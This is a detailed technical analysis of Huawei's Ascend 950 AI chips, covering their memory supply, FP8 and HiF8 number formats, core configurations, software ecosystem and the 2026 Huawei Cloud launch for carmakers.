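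Huawei could not make the same trade with the 950DT. Each of its four memory stacks has to deliver about 1 TB/s for the chip to reach 4 TB/s, and Epoch AI concludes that this takes HBM3-class memory or better. Four stacks from Huawei's stockpile of older Samsung memory would provide 64 GB at 1.6 TB/s, well short of even the smallest 950DT.

The dates in the roadmap also suggest that the 950DT had to wait for HBM. The two chips share a processor die, yet Xu scheduled the 950DT three quarters later than the 950PR. CXMT was expanding its HBM production during those months, but its HBM3 was delayed to the second half of 2026, according to Wccftech. TrendForce reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E on a small scale by September.

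The 950DT's rising price suggests that the chip has not escaped the HBM bottleneck. According to a Reuters report relayed by TrendForce, Huawei raised the indicated price by 20% to 50% within two months. The report links rising prices across the Chinese industry to a shortage of HBM, which Chinese chipmakers were buying through grey-market channels for several times what buyers elsewhere paid. The 950PR's price also rose by about a third since the start of the year, so HBM cannot be the whole explanation.

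Huawei's dependence on other companies' HBM may extend to the next generation. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Huawei told some clients to find their own HBM for the Ascend 960DT, the 950DT's successor. This would make sense only if the 960DT can use stacks that clients can buy, such as Samsung's or SK Hynix's. If so, "proprietary" memory may mean little more than Huawei's own specification or packaging, with dies or whole stacks from other manufacturers. But the report concerns a different chip, and the 950DT's HiZQ 2.0 may be more of an in-house product.

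The claim is probably right about the 950PR, if "bypassing" means using memory that needs no interposer. For the 950DT, it seems true only in the sense that Huawei uses its own memory design and does not need TSMC to package it.

### The 96 GB version

The 144 GB in Xu's keynote turned out to be a maximum. The white paper that Lockwood summarises lists the 950DT with either 144 GB or 96 GB, both at 4 TB/s. Huawei's product pages list 96 GB per chip for the Atlas 650E, a server with eight 950DTs, and for the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, the large system built from these chips. In the keynote, Xu gave the SuperPoD's total as 1,152 TB for 8,192 chips, or 144 GB each.

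Chipmakers often sell partly defective chips as cheaper versions, but that is unlikely to be the reason here. If one of the four stacks failed, the chip would have 108 GB and its bandwidth would fall to 3 TB/s. Epoch AI thinks the 96 GB version has four shorter stacks, with eight layers of memory instead of twelve. The arithmetic works with the 24-gigabit (3 GB) memory dies that Micron uses. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* found twelve of them in each 36 GB stack:

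- 4 stacks × 12 layers × 3 GB = 144 GB
- 4 stacks × 8 layers × 3 GB = 96 GB

Bandwidth stays the same because a shorter stack can have as many wires to the processor. Twelve layers of older 2 GB dies would also give 96 GB, so the capacity alone does not prove that the stacks are shorter. But eight layers are easier to make than twelve, and Epoch AI thinks CXMT is more likely to be mass-producing eight-layer stacks.

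Shorter stacks also use fewer memory dies, 32 per chip instead of 48. The dies for two 144 GB chips are enough for three 96 GB chips.

With a third less memory, the customer loses only about a fifth of the output. If the chips run the 40 GB model from the earlier example with a 1 GB cache per user, the 144 GB chip has room for 104 users and the 96 GB chip for 56. When both are full, the larger chip takes 36 ms to read its whole memory and the smaller one 24 ms, so their total output is at most about 2,900 and 2,300 tokens per second, respectively. Each user of the smaller chip also gets answers faster. The same memory dies make three small chips or two large ones, so Huawei gets about 20% more total output from the small ones, as long as it has processor dies to spare.

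The result depends on the size of the model. With 80 GB of weights, the 144 GB chip would be far better because it would have room for 64 users, compared with only 16 on the 96 GB chip. Customers can avoid the problem by spreading a model of that size over several chips, but they then depend more on the network between the chips.

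## Early 2026: inside the Ascend 950 and its FP8 arithmetic

The two chips share a processor, which first reached customers in the 950PR. Huawei sent out samples in January 2026, according to Reuters sources in BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei’s new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* (2026). On 20 March it launched the Atlas 350, a 600-watt plug-in server card with one 950PR and 112 GB of memory, according to TrendForce. The launch only just met the roadmap's first-quarter date. The Reuters sources expected mass production to begin in April and full shipments in the second half of the year. They also said the 950PR uses traditional DDR memory, further evidence that it does not use conventional HBM.

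Huawei advertised the card as 2.87 times as fast as Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* reports this ratio for 4-bit arithmetic, which the H20 does not support. Huawei probably compared 16-bit speeds, since the card's 425 TFLOPS (trillion operations per second) is 2.87 times the H20's 148.

### Four dies and up to 36 subsystems

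Huawei describes the processor in a white paper, *昇腾 950 NPU 架构白皮书* ("Ascend 950 NPU architecture white paper"). The package has two compute dies, which do the arithmetic, and two input-output dies, which exchange data with other chips and the host computer. The compute dies together contain up to 36 subsystems, each with one matrix core and two vector cores. The matrix core multiplies blocks of numbers, and the vector cores do the element-by-element work between multiplications, such as rescaling a layer's output. A 128 MB cache spans both compute dies, so programs can treat the two dies as one processor.

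Huawei's programming manual *NPU Architecture Version 351x* gives more detail on what is almost certainly the same core. It does not name the chip, but the mix of cores and the number formats it describes match the Ascend 950's. Each matrix core multiplies two 16×16 blocks of 16-bit numbers in one clock cycle, which takes 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 multiplications and as many additions, or 8,192 operations. With 8-bit integers, it multiplies a 16×32 block by a 32×16 block in the same time, which is twice the work.

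Huawei sells the processor with 36, 32 or 28 working subsystems. The peak rates, in TFLOPS, are:

| Number format | 36 subsystems | 32 subsystems | 28 subsystems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (FP16, BF16) | 547 | 486 | 425 |
| 8-bit (FP8, MXFP8, HiF8) | 1,034 | 919 | 804 |
| 4-bit (MXFP4) | 2,007 | 1,784 | 1,561 |

The 950DT comes in all three sizes, and the 950PR in the two smaller ones.

The 8-bit rate is slightly less than double the 16-bit rate because the figures include the vector cores, which do not speed up with smaller formats. In the largest version, the differences between the rows imply about 487 TFLOPS from the matrix cores at 16 bits and 60 from the vector cores. The matrix figure also agrees with the manual, if the clock runs at about 1.65 GHz:

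- 36 cores × 8,192 operations × 1.65 billion cycles per second ≈ 487 TFLOPS

The matrix cores alone therefore reach about 973 TFLOPS in FP8, a little under the 1 PFLOPS that Huawei advertises for the chip.

Huawei also changed how data moves inside the chip. In the previous generation, matrix and vector cores exchanged data through the chip's main memory, according to Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 220x*. That is awkward for language models because they alternate between the two kinds of core. To weight earlier tokens by their relevance to the current one, a model multiplies matrices to get scores, converts the scores to proportions on the vector cores, and multiplies matrices again. The new design connects the matrix and vector cores directly, so these intermediate results can stay on the chip.

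Huawei also reduced the chip's smallest memory read from 512 to 128 bytes. This speeds up access to scattered data, but not to long runs of weights. For example, when a recommendation system looks up a 128-byte entry in a huge table, the older design fetches 512 bytes and discards three quarters of them. At the 950PR's bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s, 512-byte reads would leave only 0.4 TB/s of useful data.

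### Why Huawei sells versions with fewer cores

Huawei does not seem to have explained the smaller versions. Unlike with the 96 GB memory, the most likely reason is defects, because Huawei can switch off a faulty subsystem and still sell the chip. If each of the 36 subsystems had a 95% chance of working, only 16% of processors would have all 36 working, but 97% would have at least 32. The 95% is an invented figure, and the calculation ignores defects in parts that the chip cannot do without.

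There is also a precedent in the Ascend 910B, which had fewer active cores than the original 910. CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University, attributed this to poor yields or limited manufacturing capacity. A newer process could make the problem worse. TrendForce, citing the Chinese site Eastmoney, reported that SMIC makes the 950PR on N+3, the successor to the process it used for the 910C.

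Heat may be another reason, since fewer cores use less power. Huawei says the air-cooled Atlas 650E delivers 6.43 PFLOPS in FP8 from its eight 950DTs, or 804 TFLOPS per chip, so the server uses the smallest version. It says the liquid-cooled Atlas 950 SuperPoD delivers up to 1 EFLOPS from 1,024 chips, or about 977 TFLOPS each, which the smallest version could not reach.

Having fewer cores has little effect on decode speed, because all versions of the 950DT have the same 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth. In a simple model that counts only the weights, the 28-subsystem chip reaches its arithmetic limit at about 100 simultaneous users and the full chip at about 129. Below about 100 users, the two are equally fast. In prefill and training, the 28-subsystem chip is about a fifth slower.

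### At 16 bits, the 950 is slower than the 910C

By Xu's figures, the older Ascend 910C reaches about 780 TFLOPS at 16-bit precision. The best version of the 950DT reaches 70% of that rate, and the version with 28 subsystems reaches 54%.

The best 950DT is about 1.3 times as fast in FP8 as the 910C is at 16 bits, and the smallest version is about as fast as the 910C. All of the gain in peak arithmetic speed therefore depends on using numbers with fewer bits. This fits with Reuters' sources, who said the 950PR offers only a small improvement in raw computing power over the 910C.

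Part of the explanation may be that Huawei gave more of the chip to vector processing. A diagram in Huawei's April slide presentation, *AI Full Stack Redefined* (2026), shows the matrix share of the Ascend design falling from 90% to 70% and then 50%. Graphics processors have moved the other way, from general vector work towards matrices. A chip with more vector capacity should lose less time to delays between multiplications, so the 950 may run closer to its peak than the 910C does, though peak figures can't show whether it does.

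Even the comparison with FP8 somewhat favors the new chip. Earlier Ascend chips could already double their rate by using 8-bit integers (INT8), which would take the 910C to about 1,560 trillion operations per second, more than any 950 reaches at 8 bits. The value of native FP8 therefore depends on how much better it represents a model's numbers than INT8 does.

### How FP8 stores a number

An 8-bit integer format spaces its values evenly, like the marks on a ruler. A floating-point format packs them closely near zero and spreads them out further away, much as scientific notation does. It splits the bits into a sign, an exponent and a fraction:

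- value = sign × 2^exponent × (1 + fraction)

FP8 has two common variants, named for their numbers of exponent bits (E) and fraction bits (M, for mantissa). E4M3 has one sign bit, four exponent bits and three fraction bits, so its fractions increase in steps of one eighth. E5M2 moves one bit from the fraction to the exponent, which gives it a wider range but increases the steps to one quarter.

To store 0.30 in E4M3, the chip writes it as 1.2 × 2^−2. The nearest multipliers the format allows are 1.125 and 1.25, and 1.2 is closer to 1.25. The stored value is 1.25 × 2^−2 = 0.3125, about 4% too high. Many of these errors cancel out in a matrix multiplication, because each result is the sum of thousands of products.

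The range is often a bigger problem than the rounding. The largest value E4M3 can hold is 448, and the smallest positive value is about 0.002. Weights and the values passed between layers usually fit into this range after some adjustment. Gradients, which show how to change each weight in training, can be far smaller. *Ascend HiFloat8 Format for Deep Learning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that IBM researchers tried training with E5M2 alone in 2018 and lost a lot of accuracy on some models. A year later they used E4M3 for the forward calculation and E5M2 for the gradients. Nvidia built this combination into the H100.

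### Scale factors and MXFP8

Software keeps numbers within range by multiplying them by a scale factor before conversion and dividing by it afterwards. Without scaling, gradients of 0.0001 and 0.0003 would both become zero in E4M3. Multiplied by 2^20 (about a million), they become roughly 105 and 315, which E4M3 rounds to 104 and 320. Dividing by 2^20 then gives 0.000099 and 0.000305, with errors of about 1% and 2%.

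The simplest method uses one scaling factor for a whole matrix, which has to suit the largest number even if the rest are tiny. This makes outliers so damaging to INT8. If the largest value takes the top level of 127, values a hundred times smaller can only become −1, 0 or 1. In E4M3, the same small values still get all three fraction bits.

MXFP8 limits the damage from outliers by giving each group of 32 numbers its own scaling factor. An outlier can then affect only the other 31 numbers in its group. The factor is always a power of two, so applying it only means adding to the exponent. It takes 8 bits, which raises storage to 8.25 bits per number, about 3% more than plain FP8. MXFP4 works the same way with 4-bit numbers, each of which can take only 16 values.

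### HiF8, Huawei's own format

HiF8 (HiFloat8) varies the split between exponent and fraction bits from one number to the next. Luo and colleagues designed it this way because most values in a model cluster together while a few lie far out. Numbers between about 0.125 and 16 get three fraction bits. Outside that range, the fraction shrinks to two bits and then to one, which frees bits for larger exponents. The smallest numbers have no fraction bits, so they can only be powers of two.

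Because the exponent varies in length, each number needs an extra marker to show where it ends. This marker is a "dot field" of two to four bits, which follows the sign bit and sets the exponent's length. For example, HiF8 stores 0.3125 as 0 01 10 010. The first bit is the sign, 01 means the exponent has two bits, 10 stands for an exponent of −2, and 010 is a fraction of two eighths. HiF8 stores 4,096, or 2^12, as 0 11 0100 0, with four bits for the exponent and only one for the fraction.

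The same number can therefore end up quite differently in each format:

| Original number | E4M3 | E5M2 | HiF8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.28125 | 0.25 | 0.28125 |
| 300 | 288 | 320 | 256 |
| 5,000 | out of range | 5,120 | 4,096 |
| 0.000001 | 0 | 0 | 0.00000095 |

HiF8 is as precise as E4M3 near 1 and has a wider range than E5M2, but it is the coarsest of the three for large numbers. The aim was to train a model with one format instead of two, and with less rescaling.

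Xu said HiF8 has "a precision level close to FP16". This is wrong for individual numbers, because FP16 has ten fraction bits and HiF8 has at most three. The claim could only refer to range, which is close (HiF8 covers 38 powers of two and FP16 covers 40), or to the accuracy of finished models.

### How accurate models are in these formats

Luo and colleagues tested HiF8 before any chip supported it. They rounded numbers to values that HiF8 can represent and calculated with them on existing hardware, which shows the effect on accuracy but not on speed. They trained each of seven language models, with up to 13 billion weights, once in FP16 and once with HiF8 for the inputs to the matrix multiplications. They then measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. A 13-billion-weight GPT-3 model scored 12.54 with HiF8 and 12.62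 with FP16. For LLaMA-7B, the scores were 8.28 and 8.25. Across the seven models, the two scores differed by at most 0.13. Luo and colleagues attributed the differences in their training curves to random variation between runs.

These are good results, but the training runs were short. The longest used 21 billion tokens, while developers train leading models on trillions. Some numerical problems might appear only late in training. The better runs also needed a scale factor for each matrix, updated every ten steps, so HiF8 reduces but does not remove the need for rescaling.

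Converting a finished model is riskier because the model cannot adapt to the rounding. When Luo and colleagues converted LLaMA-7B directly, its perplexity rose only from 5.00 to 5.06. But the perplexity of OPT-66B, an older Meta model, rose from 7.74 to 106.9, which made the model useless. SmoothQuant, which shifts part of the outliers' size into the weights before conversion, reduced the perplexity to 7.92.

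Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs*, compared HiF8 with its rivals on two newer models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Huawei's openPangu-7B. They converted both the weights and the values passed between layers, and ran four tests of common sense, general knowledge, science and mathematics. With plain rounding, the models kept these shares of their average 16-bit score:

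| Format | Qwen3-8B | openPangu-7B |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 100.2% | 99.5% |
| MXFP8 | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| HiF8 | 99.7% | 97.8% |
| HiF4 | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| MXFP4 | 89.8% | 91.4% |
| INT4 | 27.7% | 32.6% |

The 8-bit formats all do well, but the ranking among them is not very reliable. With SmoothQuant, openPangu-7B in HiF8 scored 101.4% of its unquantized result in mathematics, and rounding a model's numbers should not make it better at mathematics. These results don't suggest that FP8 beats INT8 for running models of this size. Outliers are a real problem, but existing software methods seem to handle them well enough at 8 bits.

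Zhao and colleagues also found why HiF8 on its own does slightly worse than MXFP8. Most of Qwen3-8B's weights lie between 2^−9 and 2^−5, or about 0.002 to 0.03. HiF8 has only one or two fraction bits there, and its most precise region, around 1, goes mostly unused. Adding a scale factor for each row of weights fixes this by moving the weights into that region, but it also takes away much of the format's simplicity.

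The case for FP8 is stronger in training, where gradients vary too much for evenly spaced integers. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (Taghian, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which large language models trained well in 8-bit floating-point formats, provided that small groups of numbers had their own scale factors. MXFP8 provides these scale factors in hardware. FP8 is also practical for inference, because some developers publish their models in FP8, and a chip with native FP8 can run them without anyone converting them and rechecking the results.

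The 950DT's highest advertised rate, about 2 PFLOPS in MXFP4, is harder to use. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, plain MXFP4 lowered the models' scores by around a tenth, and the best correction method still left a loss of 6% to 7%. HiF4, Huawei's own 4-bit format, did much better. It shares an 8-bit scale among 64 numbers and refines that scale with single-bit factors for groups of eight and four. But Huawei's roadmap includes HiF4 only for the Ascend 960. Developers can partly avoid the MXFP4 loss by training a model for the format from the start, as OpenAI did with the weights of its gpt-oss models.

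Taghian and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained models with most of the arithmetic in 4 bits. With HiF4 and no stabilising techniques, the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) was 1.55% higher than at full precision. MXFP4 needed three such techniques to get within 1.79%, and the extra high-precision work they require cancels part of the speed gained from the smaller format.

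The researchers also simulated the 4-bit arithmetic, and wrote that no Ascend chip could yet run MXFP4 natively. This conflicts with Huawei's specifications for the Atlas 350, which was already on sale. The specifications are probably right, since the card could hardly run MXFP4 at nearly four times its 16-bit rate if it had to convert everything to 16 bits first. The researchers may have had only older chips. All three studies come from Huawei employees, and none measured accuracy or speed with the 950's own low-precision arithmetic.

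### What native FP8 adds

The peak rates show how much time a chip saves by not having to convert 8-bit numbers to 16 bits first. Take the earlier example of a model with 40 billion weights and a prompt of 2,000 tokens, which needs 160 trillion operations. At peak rates, prefill would take:

| Chip | Calculating in 16 bits | Calculating in FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 205 ms | not available |
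| 950DT, 36 subsystems | 293 ms | 155 ms |
| 950DT, 28 subsystems | 376 ms | 199 ms |

Native FP8 support nearly halves the time on the 950DT, which would otherwise take longer than the 910C. It makes almost no difference in decode for a single user, because the chip then spends nearly all its time reading the weights.

Conversion also adds memory traffic. On the previous generation, vector cores would have to convert each 8-bit weight to 16 bits and pass it to the matrix cores through main memory. For each weight, the chip would read one byte, write two and read two back, which is more traffic than if the weights were stored in 16 bits. The on-chip cache can absorb some of this traffic, and INT8 models avoid the conversion because the older matrix cores can use INT8 directly. For FP8 models, though, native support probably saves memory traffic as well as arithmetic time. The 950's matrix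 cores take 8-bit numbers directly, and a circuit at their output can convert the results back to FP8 or HiF8.

It is less clear which FP8 variants the matrix cores accept. The programming manual lists E4M3 and HiF8 but not E5M2, the usual format for gradients. If the cores don't support E5M2, developers training on the 950DT would have to use HiF8 for gradients, or E4M3 with careful scaling. But the list also omits MXFP4, so it may be incomplete.

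### Two ways to program the vector cores

Until the 950, Ascend's vector cores supported only SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data"), in which one instruction applies the same operation to a whole block of numbers. On the new core, a block is 256 bytes, or 128 numbers of 16 bits. SIMD is efficient when the data lies in neat rows, but programmers have to arrange it that way, manage every transfer between memory and the core, and set signals that stop the arithmetic from starting before its data arrives. According to Huawei's manual, signals without a matching partner can make a program give abnormal results or hang.

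The 950 adds SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads), which is how Nvidia's chips work. The programmer writes instructions for one small task, called a thread, and the hardware runs many copies at once. Each copy can fetch data from a different place in memory, so in the recommendation example, every thread could look up its own product. When one group of threads is waiting for data, the hardware switches to another.

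Each vector core can run up to 2,048 threads, which share 128 KB of registers, the very fast storage that holds the numbers in use. With all 2,048 running, each thread has only 16 registers, and a complicated task may not fit. With 256 threads or fewer, each has up to 127, but the core has fewer groups of threads to switch to when one is waiting. Programmers face the same tradeoff on Nvidia's chips. SIMT can also take up to 128 KB of the local memory that SIMD programs use, so Huawei has good reason to keep both SIMT and SIMD.

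### CANN and CUDA

CUDA, the software layer for Nvidia's chips, dates from 2007, and many AI developers have never used anything else. Huawei's counterpart is CANN. Most developers do not program either one directly but write in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls ready-made routines for matrix multiplication and other common steps. When a model needs a new or faster routine, someone has often already written one for CUDA, but a developer using CANN may have to write it or ask Huawei for help, as DeepSeek did.

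"We don't support the CUDA ecosystem," Huawei's rotating chairman said, according to TMTPost's *Huawei’s Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei’s Rotating Chair*. He argued that a company that invested heavily in compatibility would be stranded if CUDA later became incompatible or unavailable. That worry is reasonable for a company under US sanctions, but Huawei's choice left customers with the work of moving their software.

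Huawei has made programming the 950 more like programming in CUDA. CANN Next, a new version of Huawei's software, organises SIMT programs into the same units as CUDA does, such as blocks of threads and the smaller groups called warps, according to Wccftech. CUDA programmers will find the concepts familiar, but programs written for Nvidia chips will not necessarily run unchanged. SIMT covers only the vector cores. The matrix cores, which do most of the arithmetic in a language model, work differently from Nvidia's, so the most important routines still need separate versions for Ascend.

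Anonymous sources told Reuters that large Chinese technology companies had been reluctant to buy the 910C in quantity but were much happier with the 950PR, partly because it was more compatible with CUDA. The sources also said ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order it. But they were describing tests of early samples, and porting a few models for a test is much easier than moving all of a company's software.

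Huawei is also trying to get outsiders to improve CANN. In August 2025 it promised to publish most of the source code by the end of the year and to open the interfaces of the compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chip. It also pledged 1,500 PFLOPS of computing power and 30,000 development boards a year for outside developers. Open code lets a customer find and fix a slow routine without waiting for Huawei. Building a stock of tested routines comparable to CUDA's will probably take years. Some existing low-level Ascend routines will first need changes to work on the 950, because Huawei removed several of the old routes between memory and the matrix cores and changed the layout of one of those cores' input buffers.

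## June 2026: Huawei announces an August launch

Huawei gave the August date on 5 June 2026, the opening day of Huawei Cloud's INSPIRE conference in Shanghai. Chen Lin, a Huawei vice president who heads its cloud business in China, announced it in a welcome speech to carmakers at a forum on smart cars. The fullest account of the speech is *华为云陈林：筑牢算力底座 共赴智行万里* (2026), published the next day by the Chinese news portal 中华网. In translation, Chen said the Ascend 950DT would "formally go online on Huawei Cloud in August". In the same sentence, Chen claimed that Ascend chips advance by "one generation a year, computing power doubled".

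The chip was not the main news of the conference. Huawei's long English release about the event, published on 8 June, mentions neither the 950DT nor August (Huawei, 2026). It announces a service for clusters of more than 100,000 cards with up to 200 EFLOPS (200,000 PFLOPS), or roughly 2 PFLOPS per card. That is about the 4-bit rate of the best 950DT, so Huawei was probably planning to use Ascend 950 chips, though the release names neither the chip nor the number format.

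### What Chen claimed and what reporters added

Chen compared the 950DT with "the previous generation", which presumably means the Ascend 910C. Most of the claims can be checked against figures that Huawei had already published:

| Chen's claim | Huawei's figures |
|---|---|
| Much better vector computing | Xu promised vector work a larger share of the chip, without a number |
| Much higher memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s, a quarter more than the 910C |
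| Much higher interconnect bandwidth | 2 TB/s, 2.5 times the 910C |
| Native FP8 | New; the 910C does not have it |
| Easier programming and model tuning | New programming method for the vector cores, but no measurement |
| Better suited to driver assistance | None |

The claim about interconnect, the links between chips, is the strongest, and the memory bandwidth claim is exaggerated. TrendForce makes the gain look bigger by describing a rise from 1.6 to 4 TB/s, but those figures compare the 950DT with the 950PR, another chip in the same series.

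In the quoted remarks, Chen does not explain why the chip would suit driver assistance. One plausible reason is that many driver-assistance models combine images from several cameras into a single map of the car's surroundings. This requires looking up many scattered points in the images, which the Ascend 950's smaller memory reads and new programming method should help with.

Several details in the coverage came from reporters. The Chinese site Mydrivers, as relayed by TrendForce, compared the August launch with the fourth-quarter date and said DeepSeek was expected to be an early user. TechRadar added the claim about a challenge to Nvidia. 中华网's account does not include the claim about the packaging bottleneck.

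WinBuzzer's *Huawei to Debut New Ascend 950DT AI Chip in August* (2026) warned that Huawei still had not published a specification for the chip, but Xu had given its memory, bandwidth and peak arithmetic performance nine months earlier.

### Does computing power double every year?

The doubling claim was not new either. In September 2025, Xu said Huawei would generally "follow a 1-year release cycle and double compute with each release". The published figures give these gains:

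| Step | Peak arithmetic | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 910C to 950DT | 1.3 times (16-bit to FP8) | 1.25 times |
| 950DT to 960 | 2 times (FP8) | 2.4 times |
| 960 to 970 | 2 times (FP8) | 1.5 times |

Computing power therefore doubles in the plans for later chips, but not in the chip Chen was announcing. The 950DT more than doubles the 910C's rate only if you compare its 4-bit rate with the 910C's 16-bit rate, which gives a factor of 2.6. Few customers could switch from 16-bit to 4-bit calculations without losing accuracy.

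Huawei's chips have also improved much more slowly in the past. Peak 16-bit speed tripled in the five and a half years between the first Ascend 910 and the 910C, doubling roughly every three and a half years. If it had doubled every year, it would have increased about 45 times. Part of the actual gain came from using two processors in the 910C instead of one.

Huawei has made its schedule more ambitious since Chen's speech. According to Lockwood's summary of a September 2026 keynote, Huawei moved the first Ascend 960 chip, the 960DT, forward to the first quarter of 2027, kept the 970 in 2028, and added a 980 for 2029. Huawei's planned system of 4,096 Ascend 960s would deliver 8 EFLOPS in FP8, or 1.95 PFLOPS per chip, nearly twice the 950DT's rate.

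These are still targets for chips that customers cannot buy. TechRadar reasonably calls it an open question whether Huawei can keep up this pace without advanced Western lithography machines. Even if it does, decode may not double in speed, because the 970 would have only about 1.5 times the 960's memory bandwidth.

### August or the fourth quarter

Reports disagreed about what would happen in August. TrendForce, following Mydrivers, described the cloud launch as earlier than the expected fourth-quarter date. *Huawei to Unveil New Ascend 950DT AI Processor in August* (2026) instead said Huawei would present the chip at a special event in August and that commercial deployment would begin in the fourth quarter.

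Chen's wording fits a service launch better than an event. The Chinese verb, 上线 (literally "go online"), usually describes a website, app or service becoming available to users. The article that predicts an event also calls the Atlas 350 a cluster, though it is a single plug-in card, so the article's details are not very reliable.

But it may be right about the fourth quarter. When Xu gave the 950PR's date in the 2025 roadmap, he said the chip would come in cards and SuperPoD servers. He also scheduled the 950DT and the Atlas 950 SuperPoD for the same quarter. The roadmap dates therefore seem to be for hardware that customers can buy. Huawei could meet both dates by installing the first chips in its own data centres in August and selling complete machines from October. If so, calling the launch "ahead of schedule" means comparing the start of a rental service with the start of hardware sales,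 and Huawei had not necessarily sped anything up.

"Launch" can also refer to different stages of a cloud service's release. Cloud companies often begin with a preview for a few chosen customers. They may then run an open test, which anyone can join but which comes with few promises about reliability, before putting the service on general sale with published prices and guarantees. Huawei Cloud uses similar stages. At the same conference, it opened AgentArts, its platform for building AI agents, as an "open beta test", and it set 30 June for open tests of a healthcare platform and a robotics platform.

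Chen's word "formally" suggests something beyond a test. But 中华网's account gives no price, number of chips, list of data centres or eligibility rules. A few servers for selected carmakers would arguably have been enough to keep the promise. Huawei could also have run models on the chips and sold only the output, without giving customers direct access to the 950DT. The full cluster service came later. In September, Huawei Cloud's chief executive Zhou Yuefeng said it would open to Chinese customers on the 30th, according to 华尔街见闻's *华为周跃峰：昇腾950智算集群将于9月30日启用* (2026).

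Some 950DTs were almost certainly running well before August. In April, hours after DeepSeek released its V4 model, Huawei said that both Ascend 950 chips already supported it (Chow and Chen, *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*). This doesn't prove that 950DTs were running, because the two chips share a processor and engineers could have done much of the work on a 950PR. Stronger evidence came on 9 June, when *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) included an analysis of a 950DT inference trace, a record of the steps a chip takes as it runs a model.

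Even after a chip works, it can take a long time to build a service with enough capacity. In April, a month after the 950PR went on sale, DeepSeek said V4's throughput would remain limited until systems built on the chip shipped in volume in the second half of the year.

### Why Huawei would start with its own cloud

Chen did not explain why this chip would reach the cloud first, though Huawei has often explained why customers should rent AI computing. In a 2024 speech, Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun) argued that many companies should not build their own AI data centres, partly because of the work needed to power, cool and maintain them (translated in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Rotating Chairman Xu Zhijun*, 2024).

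Xu also argued that new AI hardware comes out every one or two years, so a company that keeps buying ends up with several generations and has to train models on all of them together. The older chips then slow down the newer ones. If a company splits a training step evenly between old chips and new ones that are twice as fast, the new chips wait half the time, and the cluster is no faster than if all its chips were old. Software can give the faster chips more work, but that makes the job harder to manage.

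Chen's doubling claim is therefore also a sales argument for the cloud. If Huawei keeps to its plans, a carmaker that buys 950DTs in late 2026 would within months own chips with half the peak speed of the newest model. A carmaker that rents can switch to the newer model, leaving Huawei with the older chips.

Zhou also said at the time of the conference that building computing capacity on a large scale suits AI, and that public cloud gives small companies and research institutions access to advanced chips (China Daily, 2026).

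These are all reasons for customers to rent, but Huawei's own reasons for starting with the cloud have to be inferred. The most likely is that renting spreads scarce chips over many customers. Early chips and their software also tend to have faults, which Huawei's engineers can fix more easily at Huawei's own sites than at a customer's. Huawei can also open a cloud service before it has the finished server, manuals, spare parts and support staff that buyers expect.

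Huawei also controls more of the system in its own cloud. According to Converge Digest's *Huawei Cloud Unveils Agentic AI Infrastructure Stack* (2026), the close fit between Huawei's chips, network, memory systems and software sets the company apart from other cloud providers. That is an outside analyst's view of the whole product range, but it would apply to the 950DT, whose largest gain over the 910C is in its links to other chips.

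### Scarce computing and the carmakers

Chen presented the chip as an answer to a worldwide shortage of computing power and rising prices for storage media, which made models more expensive to train and update. Chen said a lasting supply of computing, predictable upgrades and efficient data handling now decided which companies would lead in driver assistance. ForkLog's *Huawei Pledges to Double AI Chip Performance Annually* translates the storage problem as rising memory costs. Chen probably meant mainly the disks and flash drives that hold driving data, because the proposed remedy was to keep rarely used data on cheaper storage.

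Chen promised steady supply, citing Huawei's own chips, its Chinese suppliers and large clusters in Gui'an, Wuhu and Inner Mongolia. The promise was bold because Huawei was short of high-bandwidth memory. Chen also cited a worldwide network of 34 regions and 102 availability zones, which are groups of data centres that can keep running if another group fails. Those figures cover all of Huawei Cloud, and not all 34 regions necessarily have Ascend chips.

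Chen gave these figures for the car business:

- more than 30 carmakers and suppliers work closely with Huawei Cloud
- more than 2 million vehicles with driver assistance connect to it each day
- 60 million other connected vehicles, or possibly 60 million in all, do the same
- more than 100,000 Ascend cards support the development of customers' driver-assistance models

Each car drives with its own computer and uses the cloud for tasks such as sending data and receiving updates. The Ascend cards train the models. Carmakers cut recordings from the road into short clips, pick out the useful ones, train a new version of the model on them and send it to the cars. According to 环球网's *华为云智能驾驶云解决方案发布,聚焦“数据生产、量产运营、模型训练* (2026), which covers the same forum, Huawei Cloud can process up to 300,000 clips a day, and developers are moving from weekly to daily model updates.

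The 100,000 cards equal about an eighth of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI estimates for 2025. Nearly all of them must be older models, since the 950PR had been on sale for less than three months.

The customer base may be less varied than one would expect from "more than 30" companies. Yinwang, which develops Huawei's Qiankun driver-assistance system, told the forum that more than 1.7 million vehicles carried the system and that it expected 3 million by the end of the year. If most of those cars connect every day, they make up the bulk of the 2 million in Chen's figure. Each company's share of the 100,000 cards can't be worked out from the number of cars, but Yinwang is probably one of the larger users. 环球网 reports that Yinwang and the carmaker Changan develop models on Huawei's Ascend cloud service, and that work with them solved the problem of keeping training stable on clusters of 10,000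 cards.

Large clusters are hard to keep running because one failed card can stop a whole training job. Yinwang said very large clusters could now recover within 10 minutes. Chen said Huawei had also adapted customers' routines and algorithms to Ascend, which improved the chips' performance and the "linearity" of clusters with more than 1,000 cards. Linearity measures how close a cluster comes to doubling its speed when the number of chips doubles. Chen described the result as a move from "usable" to "good to use", but gave no measurements.

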